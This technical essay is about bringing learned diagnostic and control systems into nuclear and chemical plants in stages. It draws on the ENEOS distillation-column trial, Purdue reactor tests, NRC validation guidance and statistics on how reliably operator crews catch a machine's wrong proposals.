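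| Consent mode | Makes proposals and acts after approval | Crews finish their checks in time, catch planted errors in the simulator and pass unaided tests | Approvals too quick for a real check, falling test scores, or an approved error |
| Limited automatic mode | Carries out a few reversible actions, such as closing B's blowdown line | Crews notice each action and can reverse it | A crew learns of an action only from its effects |
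| Routine use | Keeps the modes that passed | None, but the owner repeats the tests | A new version of the model, different sensors or a smaller crew |

The owner should set these conditions before the first stage, because a team that has spent two years on a system will be tempted to find its results good enough. Moving the machine up a stage should require a full review, but the supervisor should be able to move it down on suspicion and explain later.

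Some actions should never reach automatic mode. The proposal to isolate B, for example, may stay in consent mode for the life of the plant, even after the trial period ends and routine use begins.

### What silent running can measure

Silent running exposes the machine to conditions that simulators tend to leave out, such as drifting sensors and unfinished maintenance. Engineers compare each stored answer with the crew's diagnosis and with any later findings from the plant. The crew must not see the answers, because they might start relying on the machine before anyone knows how good it is.

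A year of silent running at one reactor will probably not include a large tube leak. If the machine makes no false reports in that year, engineers can be 95% confident that it averages fewer than about three a year. They still won't know whether it would correctly identify the leaking generator. Replaying recordings of leaks at other plants helps a little, although those plants have different instruments.

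### From consent to limited automatic action

Two simulator studies for the NRC suggest that automating the simplest actions first may not free the crew for harder work. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes the studies. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and worked through emergency procedures under either management by consent or management by exception. Management by exception led to faster responses on some tasks, but in some scenarios it increased time pressure and reported workload, particularly on the less complex tasks.

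People's ratings of their trust in the automation did not differ overall between the two modes, but the trust they reported before starting predicted how they used it. An owner who wants the machine to close B's blowdown line by itself should therefore measure the crew's workload in the simulator before and after the change, and not assume that every operator will respond in the same way.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

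ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has been through most of these stages. The plant makes synthetic rubber and purifies one of the ingredients, butadiene, in a distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), conventional controllers ran much of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

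ENEOS and its supplier, Yokogawa, built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones score well. Engineers then examined the controller's actions and trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommended settings and typed in the ones they accepted.

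The controller first ran the valves by itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, no operator took over and the column made no product outside its specification. Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026, it had been in use for more than four years.

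The staged approach worked well here partly because the task was frequent. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, day and night, six months of review would cover about 17,500 recommendations, and the 35 days would add another 3,360. A poor setting would also show up in the liquid level, and operators could correct it. A nuclear plant would probably have no large tube leak during six months of consent mode, so an owner who copied ENEOS's timetable would get far less evidence.

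The companies reported all of these results themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The companies also report that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, but no independent group has published a check of that figure.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days without a takeover, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they were nervous. Yokogawa does not report what they were told. Given these calls, the absence of takeovers doesn't show that nobody wanted one, and operators who phone for permission may not believe they have the authority to stop the machine. A plant should log such calls as objections.

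It is also unclear which version of the controller produced the record. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, it said that a new, more stable version went into use after the shutdown, in April 2022. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial used a different version from the one that ran for the following year. A plant can avoid this uncertainty by recording the version number with every recommendation.

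ENEOS gave a learned controller the routine task of keeping a level near its target, but did not hand over emergency response. Separate safety systems were in place in case the controller failed. The trial is good evidence for introducing a learned controller gradually, but it did not test whether operators would notice a wrong diagnosis during a disturbance.

### Purdue's research reactor

Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) and the University of Illinois helped to adjust the power of Purdue University's research reactor remotely. According to INL's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first used an automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod in Indiana, and the link between them ran through a commercial cloud service in Virginia.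 The system corrected small fluctuations in power without anyone at the reactor moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout.

This was a demonstration on a low-power reactor, whereas ENEOS put its controller into production. INL does not report how long the learned model ran or whether it outperformed the simpler loop, and mentions no period in which operators reviewed its recommendations. The test shows that a learned controller can make small corrections over a long-distance link while conventional protection retains priority. It provides no evidence about diagnosing faults or people checking a diagnosis.

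A separate Purdue project is closer to a machine that proposes actions. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes a system that uses one set of models to identify the reactor's state and look for anomalies. Fixed rules then limit the possible actions, and another model forecasts the effects of each. The system rules out any action that would break a safety limit and chooses the highest-scoring action that remains.

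Chatzidakis's team has tested the system with falsified sensor readings, which could mislead a machine much as swapped radiation monitors could. He notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such systems perform. The project's stated goals cover the controller, not the people who would check it. In 2025, INL planned to test another controller, ACORN, on the Purdue reactor and to build a screen for trials with people in the loop. Those trials would be more relevant to a verifier.

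### Integrated system validation

In the United States, the main test of people and machines together is integrated system validation. Crews work through scenarios in a simulator to test whether the staffing, displays, procedures and automation work together well enough. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and review criteria for the NRC. The agency's current criteria are in NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012. In workshop papers from the OECD NEA (2021), O'Hara describes the tests as performance-based, meaning that a design is judged by what crews achieve with it rather than by its features.

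Before validation, the applicant makes two simpler checks, comparing the displays and controls first with a list of what operators need for each task and then with design guidelines. For the tube leak, the first check shows whether A's water level is on the screen, and the second shows whether the operator can read it easily. Validation then shows whether crews look at that level when the machine has named B.

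The second check usually uses the guidelines in NUREG-0700. Revision 4 of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) adds a section on combining displays and controls to support the crew as a whole, including displays that everyone can see. A screen that shows both operators' entries beside the machine's answer would fall under this section. Apart from general editing, the revision did not update the section on automation systems, so designers of a learned diagnostic system should not expect new criteria there.

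Several requirements in NUREG-0711 matter for a verifier. The NRC expects an independent validation team, with no members who have ever belonged to the design team, though both teams may work for the same company. The applicant must describe each scenario in detail, including its starting conditions, faults, staffing and pass or fail measures, and cannot just promise to work out the method later. Some scenarios must use the smallest permitted crew, and the applicant should not choose only textbook accidents or scenarios that are easy to run.

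The applicant also has to script the roles of people outside the control room. In a simulated tube leak, the crew may phone for a water sample, and a tester plays the technician. If the real result would take 40 minutes but the tester reports "A is high" after three minutes, the crew has evidence it would not yet have in the plant.

Owners of existing plants need a validation when a change alters the operators' tasks, and having operators verify actions they used to initiate is clearly such a change. The NRC may not require a validation for minor changes. Retraining the model could look minor because the operators' task formally stays the same, but the new version may make different mistakes. The owner should at least repeat the scenarios that include wrong proposals.

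### Review guidance for new reactors

NUREG-0711 was designed around large water-cooled reactors. For a small reactor with few human tasks, a full review could be out of proportion to the risk and still miss what is unusual about the plant. *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (NRC, 2026) therefore describes how NRC staff can build a review plan for each application under Part 53, the newer licensing route. Staff may also use this guidance for some applications under the older routes.

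Reviewers first describe the plant and how people will run it. They then choose targets, which are the parts of the plant's operation where human actions matter most to safety and are hardest to perform reliably. For each target, they decide which parts of the applicant's human factors work to examine and which standards to apply. If a new plant had steam generators like A and B, identifying the leaking one would be an obvious target. An applicant should argue for including it even if the machine makes the diagnosis, because a reviewer who sees the task as automated may give the human check too little attention.

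Guidance on autonomous operation is less developed. On 1 May 2026, the NRC published a research report, RIL 2026-02, whose title calls it a "needs assessment". Morrow and Hughes Green explain that it defines autonomy and considers how greater autonomy affects the need for review guidance. They single out highly autonomous designs that still rely on people to step in when something unforeseen happens, because these create different problems from designs in which the operator can only shut the reactor down. A related survey of planned designs, INL's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, leaves the question of whether existing guidance is adequate to possible future reports. An applicant who wants a machine to act without approval should therefore agree on the validation plan with NRC staff before filing.

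### A validation for the tube leak

Suppose the plant has ten crews, each with two operators and a supervisor. Each crew completes 12 simulator runs, for a total of 120. The deadline is 20 minutes after the machine reports a leak, or would normally have reported one.

| Condition | Runs | What happens | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proposal | 50 | A tube leaks in A or B, and the machine names the right generator | The crew isolates it within 16 minutes, leaving a margin for error |
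| Wrong proposal | 30 | The machine names the wrong generator, or reports a tube leak when the water is escaping elsewhere | The crew never isolates the wrong generator, and deals with the real fault before the deadline |
| Missing proposal | 20 | A tube leaks, and the machine reports nothing | The crew finds the leak and isolates the right generator before the deadline |
| Machine switched off | 20 | A tube leaks, and the crew knows that it has no machine | The same |

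Each crew sees three kinds of wrong proposal. In one run, a technician has swapped the radiation monitors. In another, generator A is leaking while a stuck valve overfills generator B. In the third, the reactor is losing water through a heat exchanger, a fault that isn't on the machine's list, so isolating either generator would be wrong. In the other conditions, A and B leak equally often, because crews might otherwise learn to expect B.

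The runs with the machine switched off serve as a baseline for how crews perform without advice. If crews find the leak in 90% of those runs but catch only 60% of wrong proposals, the advice is probably doing harm, assuming the faults are equally difficult. With so few runs, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the trial can detect only large effects. If crews do worse when the machine is on but proposes nothing than when it is off, they are probably assuming that no proposal means nothing is wrong.

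Three of the eight proposals each crew receives are wrong, a much higher share than in service, so crews will become suspicious. The testers can reduce this suspicion by starting with several correct proposals and by spreading the tests over four quarterly training sessions while the machine runs silently in the plant. They should also report the results for each crew's first wrong proposal separately, because it most closely matches an error in service.

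Testing the machine on the same simulator it was trained on can also overstate its performance, because it will recognise simulated leaks more easily than real ones. Engineers should change the plant model for the test and add sensor noise and drift recorded during silent running.

### What 30 clean trials prove

If the crews catch all 30 wrong proposals, the owner might be tempted to claim that they never miss one. But with a true miss rate of 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of 30 catches in a row (0.9³⁰). After *n* independent trials without a miss, the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

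1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 trials, this is 9.5%, or about 10%. The table gives some other cases.

| Wrong proposals tested | Missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The 30 trials are not fully independent, because each crew supplies three of them. A crew that compares A with B in its first run will probably do so again. If every crew always behaved the same way, the 30 trials would provide only ten separate results, and the limit would be 26%. The actual limit lies between 10% and 26%. Adding more crews therefore helps more than giving the same crews more runs.

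A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good arrangements. Crews with a true miss rate of 5% would complete 30 trials without a miss only about 21% of the time. If the rule allows one miss, they would pass about 55% of the time, but the owner could then claim only that the miss rate is below 15%. The owner has to choose the rule before the trials begin, and should investigate any miss even if the crews pass.

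Repeating the trial each year adds evidence, as long as the model, displays and crews' training stay much the same. Two clean years would bring the limit for independent trials down to 5%. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, which is impractical. If the safety case requires a figure that low, the designer has to reduce the harm from a wrong isolation or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the crew.

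### What human reliability analysis can add

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task, so that a plant's risk assessment can include human error alongside equipment failure. An analyst breaks the task into steps, works out how each could go wrong, and adjusts a basic error rate for conditions such as time pressure and training. In SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, the basic rate for a diagnosis is one in 100. High stress doubles it, and missing or misleading instruments multiply it by 50.

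These numbers are rough, but they help a designer decide what to fix first. In the tube-leak example, preventing swapped monitors would probably do far more good than making the control room calmer. The analysis can also include the technician's mistake as a single event that misleads both the machine and the crew. Analysts call such latent errors type A failures, and Bye reports that many are discussing whether these failures will become more dominant.

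Bye asks whether analysts should treat a human and an AI system separately or as one. He thinks AI may not create new kinds of failure beyond those of other automation, because the person's role matters, not how engineers built the machine. Most modern methods start from the person, so he expects them to remain usable. That is plausible for listing possible failures, but calculating how often they will happen is harder.

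An analyst who multiplies the machine's error rate of 0.005 by SPAR-H's basic rate of 0.01 gets one approved error in 20,000 proposals. The earlier formula for missed errors, with a 25% miss rate and some shared causes, gave one in 500, 40 times as many. The basic rate describes diagnoses in general, but the analyst needs the rate at which people fail when the machine has already failed. Those cases are harder than average, and the operator judges them with the machine's wrong answer in front of her.

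The analyst therefore has to consider the machine and the crew together. One way is to draw a tree that branches first on whether the machine is right, wrong, silent or off, then on whether the operator's own readings are sound, and finally on whether the crew finds the fault. The validation provides estimates for the last branches. NUREG-0711 has applicants use validation this way to check the assumptions about important human actions before they finish the risk calculation.

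Using those estimates from another plant is risky. According to a research report for the NRC, findings from one simulator study often have limited application to others because plants and study designs differ so much. The analyst should run the calculation with both ends of the range from the plant's own trial. If the plant is acceptably safe with a miss rate of 10% but not with 26%, the evidence isn't yet good enough to rely on the crew's check.

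### What to monitor in service

Once the machine makes real proposals, the owner needs to know whether people are still checking them as they did in the trial. The plant's own logs can provide much of this information and, unlike eye trackers, do not intrude on daily work. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a further analysis of the formaldehyde plant trial, used reaction times, the number of procedures and diagrams opened, and the alarms people silenced or acknowledged to predict whether a person would handle an alarm correctly.

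Companies rarely analyse such records, and Amazu and colleagues found with data from a gas producer that the way a company stores them can make useful measures hard to extract. The owner should therefore decide what to log before silent running begins, and check that engineers can reconstruct a complete decision from the log.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal to approval | Approvals too quick to include a comparison of A and B | Crews also get faster with practice |
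| Instruments consulted before approval | Approvals without a look at the other generator | An open display does not prove that anyone considered it |
| Rejections, and whether they were correct | Errors caught and good proposals refused | Approved errors stay hidden unless engineers also review approvals |
| Unaided test results | Fading skill in diagnosis | Familiar or easy cases inflate the score |

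The average approval time is less useful than the number of approvals made too quickly for any real check. Suppose the plant receives 200 proposals a year, and comparing the relevant readings takes at least 90 seconds. If approvals faster than that rise from six a year to 40, the average may hardly change, but a fifth of the proposals are now approved without a proper check.

An engineer who did not take part in the decision needs to review each rejection. If crews reject 2% of proposals, that is only about four rejections a year, so the engineer can examine each one closely. The engineer should also review a random sample of approvals, without knowing at first what the machine proposed. At an error rate of 0.5%, only about one proposal a year would be wrong, so simulator runs with wrong proposals have to continue after the machine enters routine use.

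The measures are most informative when read together. If approvals become faster while crews still consult both generators and score well on unaided tests, the crews have probably become more skilled. If approvals become faster, fewer people look at A, and the unaided detection rate falls from 75% to 65%, the owner should return to an earlier stage without waiting for an accident. The machine can go back to silent running for a quarter while the crews diagnose every disturbance themselves. Before restoring consent mode, the owner should repeat the unaided tests and the runs with wrong proposals.
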